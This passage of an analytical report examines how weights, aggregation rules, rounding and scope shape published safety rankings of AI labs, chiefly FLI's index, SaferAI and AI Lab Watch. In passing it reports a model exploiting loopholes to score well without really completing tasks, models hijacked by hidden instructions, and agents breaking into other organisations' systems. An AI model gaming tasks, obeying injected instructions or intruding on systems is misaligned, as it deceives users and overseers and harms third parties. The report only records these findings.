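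The tie on evaluations also doesn't reflect OpenAI's lead in FLI's risk assessment domain. If that lead is more than a third of a grade point, and the other marks stay the same, OpenAI comes first when evaluations have half the weight. In the full FLI index, OpenAI needed that weight to be at least 57%. The threshold is lower here because the list of four subjects leaves out governance and current harms, the two domains where Anthropic's grades are furthest above OpenAI's. People who would debate whether governance deserves 15% or 25% may not notice that leaving it out gives it a weight of zero.

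### Where weights come from

The simplest method is to give every category equal weight, as FLI does with its domains. This saves the scorer from defending a long list of numbers, but it is less neutral than it looks, because a subject's total weight depends on how the scorer divides up the categories. If FLI split current harms into two domains, one for benchmark results and one for real incidents, their share would rise from one sixth (17%) to two sevenths (29%) without anyone having to argue that current harms had become more important.

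Scorers can also set weights according to their own view of what matters. Stelling and colleagues do this within their four dimensions, and Stein-Perlman does it on AI Lab Watch. Because the weights are stated openly, critics can change any they disagree with, recalculate the scores and see whether the ranking changes. However, the ranking reflects the opinions of one person or team, and readers who skip the methodology may mistake those opinions for measurements.

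FLI uses a third method within its domains, where it leaves the weights to its expert reviewers. They see the evidence on each indicator but give each company a single grade for the whole domain. FLI says it imposed no fixed weights so that reviewers could emphasise what they thought most critical. This lets reviewers recognise that an excellent set of tests is worth little if the company ignored the results, which a fixed formula would miss. They can also give less weight to an indicator when the evidence for it is poor.

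Outsiders can't check reviewers' unstated weights. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer grades every domain. It acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent. If two reviewers give Meta different grades for governance, they may disagree about the evidence or about how much a non-disparagement agreement should count against a decent whistleblowing policy, and the average of their grades doesn't show which.

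Reviewers with discretion can also give the same indicator different weights for different companies. Military use of AI was a new indicator in the Summer 2026 edition, and FLI reports that reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which had moved into national security early and had a reported link to a strike on a school. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships. There may be good reasons to judge Anthropic's case more severely, but if an indicator has more weight for one company than for another, a company could score lower than a competitor in a domain despite doing at least as well on every indicator in it.

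### Weights that nobody chose

Even a scorer who publishes every weight can end up with weights that nobody would have picked. FLI's equal weights for domains of different sizes are one example. If reviewers count the indicators within a domain equally, which they don't have to, each indicator has the following share of the total:

| Domain | Indicators | Share of the total for each indicator |
|---|---|---|
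| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Together these three make up 12.5% of the total, compared with 2.8% for the indicator on whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. FLI probably did not mean whistleblowing to count for more than four times as much as dangerous-capability evaluations, although a high weight could be justified because whistleblowers can expose failures that no other indicator would catch.

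Adding indicators also changes these shares. Current harms had seven indicators in the Winter 2025 edition and now has nine, after FLI added military use and major safety incidents. Each of the original seven has fallen from about 2.4% of the total to 1.9%. Part of any change in a company's grade for current harms could therefore come from this dilution rather than from changes in its conduct or benchmark results.

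Counting all 37 indicators equally would avoid the problem, but it would give information sharing 27% of the total weight and governance 11%, simply because FLI used more indicators for disclosure. The order would still match the one from the letter grades, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the first four places and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in the last three.

SaferAI's hierarchy of criteria hides weights in a different way. In its July 2025 scores, one criterion asked whether a company had at least described in words how much risk it would tolerate. That criterion had a third of its subgroup, which had 80% of its group, which had 35% of its dimension, which had a quarter of the total. Multiplying these gives

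$$0.33 \times 0.80 \times 0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 2.3\%$$

The two other criteria in the subgroup were whether the company had expressed the same tolerance partly or fully in numbers. All three therefore give credit for versions of the same practice, and together they made up 7% of the total. A reader who saw only "33%" beside each criterion couldn't tell how much it counted toward the total.

A domain's influence on the order also depends on how widely its grades vary. FLI gives existential safety the same weight as governance, but existential safety separates the companies much less. Its grades run only from F to D+, so using the letter values, it adds at most about 0.2 points to the gap between any two companies. Governance grades run from F to B and can add 0.5. Six companies have an F for existential safety, so it contributes almost nothing to the order among them. Doubling its weight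 would mainly lower everyone's score, though somebody who thinks preparing for extreme risks matters most might want to do so.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli argue in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013) that people read a weight as a measure of importance, whereas in a weighted average it sets how many points in one domain make up for a point lost in another. They propose measuring a component's importance by how much less the composite scores would vary, on average, if that component were fixed. To make governance and existential safety matter equally in this sense, a scorer would need to give existential safety more weight or spread its marks over a wider range.

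Rescaling the existential safety grades so that the best company got full marks would move Anthropic and OpenAI from a D+ to the top of the scale without any improvement in their plans, which FLI's reviewers thought were inadequate. FLI's absolute scale preserves that judgement, but it also means the domain has little effect on how the companies rank.

### Testing many weights at once

Trying four sets of weights, as above, invites the suspicion that somebody chose the four that suited them. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), recommend testing how far a ranking depends on the choices behind it. For weights, a computer can do this by trying thousands of random combinations:

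1. For each domain, draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculate $-\ln u$. Divide each result by the sum of them all. This gives a set of weights that add up to 1, and makes every possible set equally likely.
2. Calculate each company's composite score with those weights and put the companies in order.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each company takes each place.

For FLI's letter grades we can calculate the answer that such a simulation would approach. If lab $B$ beats lab $A$ in only one domain, by $g$, and lab $A$'s leads in the others are $d_1$, $d_2$ and so on, the share of all possible weights that put $B$ ahead is

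$$\frac{g}{g + d_1} \times \frac{g}{g + d_2} \times \dots$$

Alibaba Cloud beats Meta by 1.0 on current harms. Meta leads by 1.3 on risk assessment, 1.0 on safety frameworks, 0.6 on governance and 0.3 on information sharing, and they tie on existential safety. The share of weights that put Alibaba Cloud ahead is therefore 1/(2.3 × 2.0 × 1.6 × 1.3), or about 10%. Similar calculations for the other pairs give the full distribution:

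| Company | Published rank | Share of possible weights that give each rank | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1st: 100% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2nd: 100% | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3rd: 100% | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4th: 90%, 5th: 3%, 6th: 7% | 4–6 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5th: 7%, 6th: 53%, 7th: 40% | 5–7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 4th: 10%, 5th: 67%, 6th: 22% | 4–6 |
| xAI | 7 | 5th: 22%, 6th: 18%, 7th: 46%, 8th: 14% | 5–8 |
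| DeepSeek | 8 | 7th: 14%, 8th: 86% | 7–8 |
| Mistral | 9 | 9th: 100% | 9 |

"Fifth to eighth" is a more informative ranking for xAI than "seventh". Seventh is its most common position, but it ranks elsewhere under more than half of all possible weights. Anthropic's first place doesn't depend on FLI's decision to count its domains equally.

The table uses letter grades, which makes some positions look more certain than they are. Alibaba Cloud has a D- for governance where Z.ai has an F, and their other grades are the same, so on letters Alibaba Cloud can't rank below Z.ai under any weights. But Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 in the published scores, so it must have done slightly better than Alibaba Cloud within at least one of the grades they share. The letters also hide OpenAI's lead in risk assessment, which is why Anthropic appears to be first under every possible set of weights. With the underlying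 scores, OpenAI would come first in a few of the random draws that put most of the weight on risk assessment.

Treating all weights as equally likely is also debatable. Some of the random sets give a single domain 80% of the total, which few people would defend. A scorer could instead keep each weight between half and double an equal share, which is 8.3% to 33.3% for each of FLI's six domains. Meta can still lose fourth place within those limits, but only just. It falls 0.07 points behind Alibaba Cloud if current harms and existential safety get a third of the weight each and the other four domains get the minimum. xAI can still reach fifth place fairly easily, for example if risk assessment and safety frameworks get a third each.

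Trying random weights shows only how much the order depends on the weights. If the same weakness affects the marks in every domain, the order can stay the same under any weights and still be wrong. The reliance on disclosure may be such a weakness, since it affects the marks in most of FLI's domains. A fuller test would also vary the marks, for instance by drawing each score at random from within its letter grade and replacing each missing item with a range of plausible values. For the four American labs compared earlier, this test would sometimes give OpenAI or Anthropic its missing security point, and the lab in first place would then change even if the weights stayed the same.

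## Averages, minimum standards and rounding

The calculations so far changed the weights or the marks but always took an average. An average lets a company make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. Going by the letter grades in the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic would still come first if it had got an F for risk assessment instead of a C+, with an average of 2.17 against 2.10 for OpenAI. On the published totals, however, Anthropic would be at most 0.07 behind.

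### When one strength can make up for another weakness

The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with strong watermarking, which helps people recognise AI-generated images. In an average, a high score for watermarking can offset a low score for security. But good watermarking does not make up for poor security, because anyone who stole the parameters of a Google model could run it with the watermarks turned off.

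Some protections make up for weaknesses in others. Suppose an attacker has to get past a model's training to refuse and then past a separate filter, and that the two fail independently. At one lab, each fails 10% of the time, so both fail 1% of the time. At another, the filter fails 50% of the time but the refusals fail only 1% of the time, so both fail 0.5% of the time. The second lab is safer overall, despite its worse filter, because its model refuses more reliably.

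When an attacker needs only one way in, security depends mostly on the weakest defence. If misuse through the company's own service would succeed 1% of the time and theft 40%, an attacker will choose theft, and further work on the filters will hardly help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies this reasoning to the whole industry. If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available.

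Other practices are worth little without each other. A lab that finds 90% of its models' dangers but fixes only 10% of those it finds has fixed 9% of all the dangers, while a lab that finds half and fixes half of those has fixed 25%. Averaging the finding and fixing rates gives both labs the same score, 50%.

A lab's strengths and weaknesses can also be in different products. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tests models on its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with instructions hidden in the content it was processing, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. In a different test, Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes 62.8% of the time to score well without really completing the task. A developer who gives Flash a programming job isn't protected by Argon's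 resistance to hijacking.

### Four rules for combining scores

Scorers who don't want full compensation have several alternatives. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, compare 13 methods for measuring countries' wellbeing, where good incomes may not make up for bad health. They give a general formula that covers several common rules. With equal weights, it is

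$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The lower $p$ is, the more a single low mark pulls down the result. Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ marks. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest mark. A scorer can also set a minimum standard, exclude every lab that misses it and average the marks of the rest.

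These rules can disagree about Alder and Birch. Alder has 9 for its framework, 7 for its evaluations and 2 for security, while Birch has 5, 6 and 6:

| Rule | Formula | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$ | 6.00 | 5.67 |
| Geometric mean | $(x_1 \times \dots \times x_n)^{1/n}$ | 5.01 | 5.65 |
| Lowest score | $\min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ | 2 | 5 |
| Minimum of 4, then average | $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/n$ if every $x \geq 4$ | Excluded | 5.67 |

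Alder leads only on the arithmetic mean. The next table applies the same rules to FLI's letter grades for its six domains, converted to numbers on FLI's scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The minimum standard here is a published safety framework.

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest grade | Place if a published framework is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | D+ | 1 |
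| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | D+ | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | D | 3 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | F | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | F | Excluded |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | F | Excluded |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | F | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | F | Excluded |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | F | Excluded |

Anthropic ranks first under every rule, although OpenAI ties with it when companies are ranked by their lowest grade. The choice of rule affects the order much more below third place.

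### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean is suitable when harms are separate and add up, and each extra point prevents the same amount of harm whatever the lab's current score. It can give the same score to a lab that is mediocre in every area and one that is excellent in all but one, where it is severely lacking.

Raising a mark from 1 to 2 increases the geometric mean by the same proportion as raising it from 2 to 4, so a one-point rise helps a lab most where its mark is lowest. That suits practices that depend on each other. For the two labs that find and fix dangers at different rates, the geometric means are 30% and 50%, which puts the more effective lab first. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that the United Nations' Human Development Index uses a geometric mean, but warn that the method needs every score to be above zero.

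FLI's grades don't meet that condition. Meta has one F and Mistral has five, yet both get a geometric mean of zero, so the rule ignores all their other grades. At least some of the Fs also stand for scores above zero. Mistral's published total of 0.33 means its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- for information sharing can account for at most 1.0 of that, so its five Fs must average about 0.2 or more. If the score behind Meta's single F was 0.5, Meta's geometric mean would be 1.05 instead of zero.

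A common fix is to replace zeros with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, sets a floor of one billionth. Meta's geometric mean on FLI's letter grades would be 0.04 with that floor and 0.80 with a floor of 0.1. How much an F lowers the average therefore depends on a technical setting that few readers would notice. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025) instead uses a penalised average, which is sensitive to low scores but does not fall to zero because of one zero.

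Taking the lowest score makes sense if an attacker can find a lab's weakest point and go straight to it. It makes less sense for FLI's domains. Existential safety is the lowest grade, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies, so ranking them by lowest grade is the same as ranking them on existential safety and ignoring the other five domains. That domain covers plans and research for controlling future systems, so a low grade there doesn't mean an attacker has a weakness to exploit today. The rule also creates odd incentives, since Anthropic could let its governance grade fall from B to D+ without lowering its overall score.

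We can recover some of the lost information by breaking ties on the second-lowest grade, then the third-lowest, and so on. This puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, because Anthropic's second-lowest grade is a C+ and OpenAI's is a C. It also separates all six companies with an F, in the same order as their arithmetic means in the table. If FLI published decimals for each domain, there probably wouldn't be a tie at the top, since Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, including existential safety.

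A scorer who can't decide how much compensation to allow can show a range instead. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes an interval that covers different degrees of compensation. If the interval ran from a company's lowest grade to its arithmetic mean, it would be 1.3 to 2.55 for Anthropic, 1.3 to 2.10 for OpenAI, 1.0 to 1.95 for Google DeepMind and 0 to 1.05 for Meta. A wide interval shows that a company's average depends on high grades offsetting a serious weakness.

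### Where to set a minimum standard

Minimum standards fit the way many people choose. A business may not care exactly how good a supplier's governance is, but may refuse to buy from one with no safety framework. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents an index of how far AI developers let affected people influence their work. The index averages four groups of indicators, but for procurement and safety-critical uses Mushkani recommends minimum scores overall and in each group. These minimums apply to a score that counts missing evidence as zero, so a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

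Requiring a published framework removes Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral from FLI's list. It also moves xAI from seventh to fifth, even though xAI's thresholds are non-binding. A company can publish a bad framework and still meet this standard.

Requiring a minimum grade is more demanding, but the result then depends on exactly where the line falls:

| Minimum grade in every domain | Companies that pass |
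|---|---|
| D | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| C- | None |

A third of a letter grade in one domain decides whether Google DeepMind passes. If it fails, its strengths in other domains don't count, and it gets the same result as a company that failed in every domain. A lab that passes comfortably also has little reason to improve, unless the scorer ranks the passing labs too.

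Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand, based on defences that other developers already use. A company can hardly object that such a standard is impossible to meet, but the best current practice may still be inadequate.

A minimum standard set at what safety requires could exclude every company. Somebody who agrees with FLI's reviewers that the companies' plans for existential safety are inadequate could reasonably conclude that none of them passes. Ranking by average can't produce that result, because it always puts some company first. A regulator deciding whether to allow a dangerous new model therefore has good reason to prefer a minimum standard, though it is less helpful to an engineer choosing between two job offers.

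### Turning letters into numbers

Letter grades are ordered categories. A B is better than a C, but we can't tell from the letters alone whether the step from C to B is worth as much as the step from D to C. To average grades, a scorer has to decide how many points each step is worth. FLI makes the step between adjacent grades 0.3 or 0.4 points, except for the step from F to D-, which is 0.7.

Suppose Alder gets a C+ and an F in two domains while Birch gets a D+ and a D. Under FLI's values, both average 1.15. A scorer who thinks failing is much worse than barely passing might value an F at −1, which would lower Alder's average to 0.65, behind Birch's. Another who thinks a C+ shows real competence while both D grades are nearly worthless would put Alder ahead.

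FLI's domain grades turn out to be unusually robust to this problem. We can sort each company's six grades from best to worst and compare them position by position:

| Company | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D | D- | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | C- | D | D- | F | F | F |
| xAI | D | D | D- | F | F | F |

Alibaba Cloud's grade is at least as good as Z.ai's in every position, and Z.ai's is at least as good as xAI's. With equal weights, changing the numbers assigned to the letters therefore can't reverse the order of these labs, as long as a better letter never gets a smaller number. The same is true of every other neighbouring pair when the labs are ranked by the arithmetic mean calculated from their letters.

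However, this check covers only the last step. FLI had already converted the individual reviewers' letter grades to numbers and averaged them to produce each domain grade. Different values for the letters could have changed those averages, and outsiders can't test this without the individual grades.

### How rounding changes the grades

The earlier calculations assumed that FLI rounds down when it converts averages back into letters, and its overall grades support this. Anthropic's 2.66 is only 0.04 below a B-, but its published grade is a C+. All 24 overall grades in the scorecards for Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 are consistent with rounding down, and 13 of them would be higher if FLI rounded to the nearest letter. FLI seems to round domain scores down too. All nine published totals for Summer 2026 are higher than the averages of the companies' domain letters, by between 0.06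 and 0.31. If FLI rounded domain scores to the nearest letter, we would expect some of the totals to be lower.

Rounding down is a legitimate choice, and FLI does describe its letter values as "grade boundaries". But the choice has a large effect on how the Summer 2026 results look:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
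| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of FLI's key findings was that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If FLI had rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would have failed, missing a D- by 0.02.

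A small change in score can change a lab's grade when the score is close to a boundary. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, just above the boundary for a C+, and 2.28 the following summer, just below it, so its grade fell to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Two reviewers had left the panel between the editions and one had joined, which could easily account for a change as small as OpenAI's.

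FLI's report gives OpenAI two different grades for the same score. The table shows a C, while the text introducing the results gives "C+, 2.28". Rounding to the nearest grade would explain the C+, but the same sentence also gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is closer to a B-. The C+ for OpenAI is therefore probably a mistake. FLI's two-page summary gives OpenAI a C, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C. Readers could think the two companies had tied, although OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher and was only 0.02 short of a C+.

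Rounding also explains why Alibaba Cloud leads Z.ai by 0.68 to 0.57 when we rebuild the totals from the letters, but trails it by 0.01 in the published scores. Z.ai's six domain scores add up to about 5.28 and its letters to 3.4, so rounding removed about 1.88 points, compared with about 1.12 for Alibaba Cloud. An F covers everything from 0 to 0.7, about twice the range of any other letter the companies received, and Z.ai has three Fs. Recalculating the ranking from the letters therefore loses the most information about the companies at the bottom, whose scores are also the closest together.

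The decimals, by contrast, make the scores look more precise than they are. If five reviewers graded a domain and one had marked Z.ai a third of a letter lower, Z.ai's score would have fallen by 0.06 in that domain and by 0.01 overall, eliminating its lead over Alibaba Cloud.

### When to report tiers or ties

A scorer should report a tie when the order of two companies depends on choices that a careful person could easily have made differently. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI are the clearest case in the Summer 2026 index. The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud depends on rounding, and any of the three could come fifth if we left out current harms. Calling them joint fifth would be more accurate than giving them separate places.

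Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can be ranked separately, because their order is the same on the arithmetic and geometric means and only very lopsided weights would change it. Meta can keep fourth place, since it leads Z.ai by 0.44 and stays fourth under most weights. A fair summary would therefore list the first four companies in order, rank the next three as tied, and place DeepSeek and Mistral below them.

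FLI groups the companies differently in its Summer 2026 results, with Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in one tier and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral below them with failing grades. But Alibaba Cloud leads xAI by only 0.22 points, half of Meta's lead over Z.ai within the same tier. FLI's lower dividing line follows the boundary between a D- and an F, so these tiers have the same problem as the rounded grades. It is better to draw lines at wide gaps between scores, even if the tiers then contain different numbers of companies.

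A simple rule such as "treat any gap below 0.25 as a tie" also gives inconsistent results. Alibaba Cloud would tie with xAI, and xAI with DeepSeek, but Alibaba Cloud would rank ahead of DeepSeek. Merging every chain of ties would put Z.ai, at 0.88, level with Mistral, at 0.33. Ranges of possible ranks, like those calculated earlier from random weights, avoid this problem because they can overlap without putting all the labs in the same tier. Each release of Mushkani's index includes such ranges.

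## Why published rankings disagree

Two companies can be almost level in one ranking and far apart in another. At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind led Meta by 21% to 5% in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32 in its Summer 2026 index. All three rely mainly on public information, so most of the difference must come from what they looked for and how they scored it.

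### What SaferAI credited

SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, and Meta's is more explicit than Google DeepMind's in several places. Meta's framework sets out threat scenarios and the chains of events that could lead to each catastrophe, which earned it 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the 12 companies. Meta also made more detailed commitments to monitoring its models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

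However, Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores is so small that it is better described as a near tie. Meta is ahead by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and 3 on governance, but 7 behind on risk treatment, which covers the protections themselves. Weighting the four dimensions equally gives Meta a lead of about 0.75 points. Google DeepMind would draw level if risk treatment had about 32% of the weight instead of 25%.

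SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME in July 2025 that Google had scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Google DeepMind replied that the recent reports did not cover all of its safety work. Both statements can be true, because SaferAI gives credit only for commitments.

SaferAI itself once ranked the two companies in the opposite order. In October 2024 Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI later stopped counting research papers, which probably hurt Google DeepMind. But companies also published new frameworks between the two rounds, and SaferAI made its method more detailed, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the reversal.

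### What AI Lab Watch counts

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman lists actions that companies could take to avert extreme risks and records how far each company has taken them. The site's scores on 13 July 2025, in AI Lab Watch, included these:

| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether its models have dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
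| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse of models it offers online | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect models and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
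| Sharing risk information | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** |

Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in every category, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead. After weighting, risk assessment accounts for 7.6 points of the 16-point gap and safety research for another 3.9. Meta got 1% for risk assessment, although SaferAI thought Meta's framework described threats better than any other company's. Meta's rank depends on whether the scorer counts describing how a model could cause a disaster or testing whether it can.

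Stein-Perlman's worry about existential catastrophe shapes the whole scorecard. It has no category for privacy, bias or chatbots that harm vulnerable users. In the security category, companies are scored on whether they are preparing for attacks by the world's most capable hackers once AI is massively speeding up research, so a company with good defences against ordinary criminals today could still get zero. Somebody who fears engineered pandemics more than scheming AI might object that scheming has nearly twice the weight of misuse.

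His priorities can lead him to judge a company more harshly than SaferAI does. When OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, Stein-Perlman called the new version clearly better but "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". SaferAI later ranked OpenAI second of 12 companies, though with a score of only 33%.

The weights reflect both how important a category currently is for safety and how much its criteria reveal, so an important subject can get a low weight because there is little good evidence about it. That is a sensible way to limit noise, but it means the 12% for extreme security doesn't show how much Stein-Perlman thinks security matters.

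Stein-Perlman has mixed feelings about his numbers, which he calls largely judgement calls, so Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked in the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* why the site had so many of them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing it. One of the site's designers added that the site would otherwise be a huge amount of prose, and that the numbers help readers find the interesting parts, such as categories where companies differ widely.

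Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the descriptions but thought it silly to give scores "based on guesswork". He asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, and three months later nobody had answered him. The scorecard's structure suggests that 100% would mean taking all the listed actions, but lower scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's 27% doesn't mean it has removed 27% of the danger, or even taken 27% of the actions, since some count for more than others.

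Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, according to FLI. The scores therefore don't cover the year since, when companies rewrote their frameworks and their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The site is now most useful for its list of what companies should do, because the list goes out of date more slowly than the scores.

### Three sources of disagreement

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct have the same problem. Investors buy these ratings to compare companies, and the agencies that sell them often disagree. In Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, the researchers matched the methods of six agencies to one common list of categories. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

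- Scope: the agencies include different categories.
- Measurement: they assess the same category differently.
- Weights: they disagree about how much each category should count.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose one scorer gives Alder, one of our fictional labs, 8 for its framework and 4 for its security, and counts them equally. Another gives it 5 and 4, adds a mark of 3 for evaluations, and weights the three at 50%, 20% and 30%. We can start from the first score and change one thing at a time:

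| Step | Alder's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer's result | 6.0 | |
| Use the second scorer's marks for the same two categories (measurement) | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Add evaluations, with equal weights (scope) | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Use the second scorer's weights (weights) | 4.2 | +0.2 |

The exact split depends on the order of the steps. If we had added evaluations before changing the marks, scope and measurement would each have taken off 1.0, but weights would still have made the smallest difference.

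Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement between the ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories.

Some of this probably applies to AI labs too. Google DeepMind leads in every AI Lab Watch category, so weights cannot explain why AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree about Meta. The order of the top three companies in FLI's index also stays the same unless the weights are very lopsided.

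Rankings can also disagree because scorers measure the same indicators differently. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain, yet in December 2025 it gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its framework and Meta a D+, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally that month. FLI's reviewers may have judged how good the commitments were, whereas SaferAI mainly checks whether they exist. The reviewers may also have emphasised different indicators, since FLI lets them choose. There may be a rater effect too, since a reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's research might read its vague promises more generously.

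But the 6% for weights understates how much they matter in designing a safety ranking, because much of what looks like disagreement about scope is disagreement about importance. When an ESG agency leaves out a category altogether, Berg and colleagues count that as a difference in scope. A scorer who thinks a subject doesn't matter will often leave it out, which has the same effect as giving it no weight. For example, AI Lab Watch leaves out most present harms, while FLI gives them a sixth of the total.

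Scope probably explains more of the disagreement about AI labs than it does for ESG ratings. ESG agencies try to rate roughly the same thing, whereas SaferAI set out to assess documents and the transparency index measures what companies disclose. Calculating reliably how much each cause contributes to the disagreement would be hard, because only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all five of the main scorings.

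Weights can also matter a lot when companies have close scores. Google DeepMind leads OpenAI on AI Lab Watch by 3.6 points, mostly because of its safety research and planning, but OpenAI is 19 points ahead on sharing risk information. If that category had about 23% of the weight instead of 8%, and the other weights stayed in proportion to each other, the two companies would tie.

### Where the scorings agree

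The next table ranks the four companies only against one another. SaferAI's 2024 places follow from the changes that TIME and Semafor reported. The places in FLI's first edition come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and those in the next edition come from the Future of Life Institute's own scores. In the transparency index, OpenAI and Meta took the last two places among the six companies scored in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

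| Scoring | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | October 2024 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| FLI | December 2024 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| White House commitments study | Evidence to December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| FLI | July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| SaferAI | July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| FLI | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
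| SaferAI | December 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Transparency index | December 2025 | 1 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| FLI | July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Anthropic comes first in nine of the ten rows, and Meta comes last in at least seven. The order of OpenAI and Google is less clear. Google scored higher in SaferAI's and FLI's 2024 ratings, but OpenAI has scored higher in both since July 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so its December order may no longer hold.

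Rankings in the transparency index have changed the most. Among the same six companies, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, so a company's reputation for openness can go out of date within two years.

The ten rows come from only five scorers, with four from FLI and three from SaferAI, so they are much less evidence than ten independent opinions. Three of the five scorers also share material. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, and for its existential safety domain it draws on AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, adding later papers and companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover.

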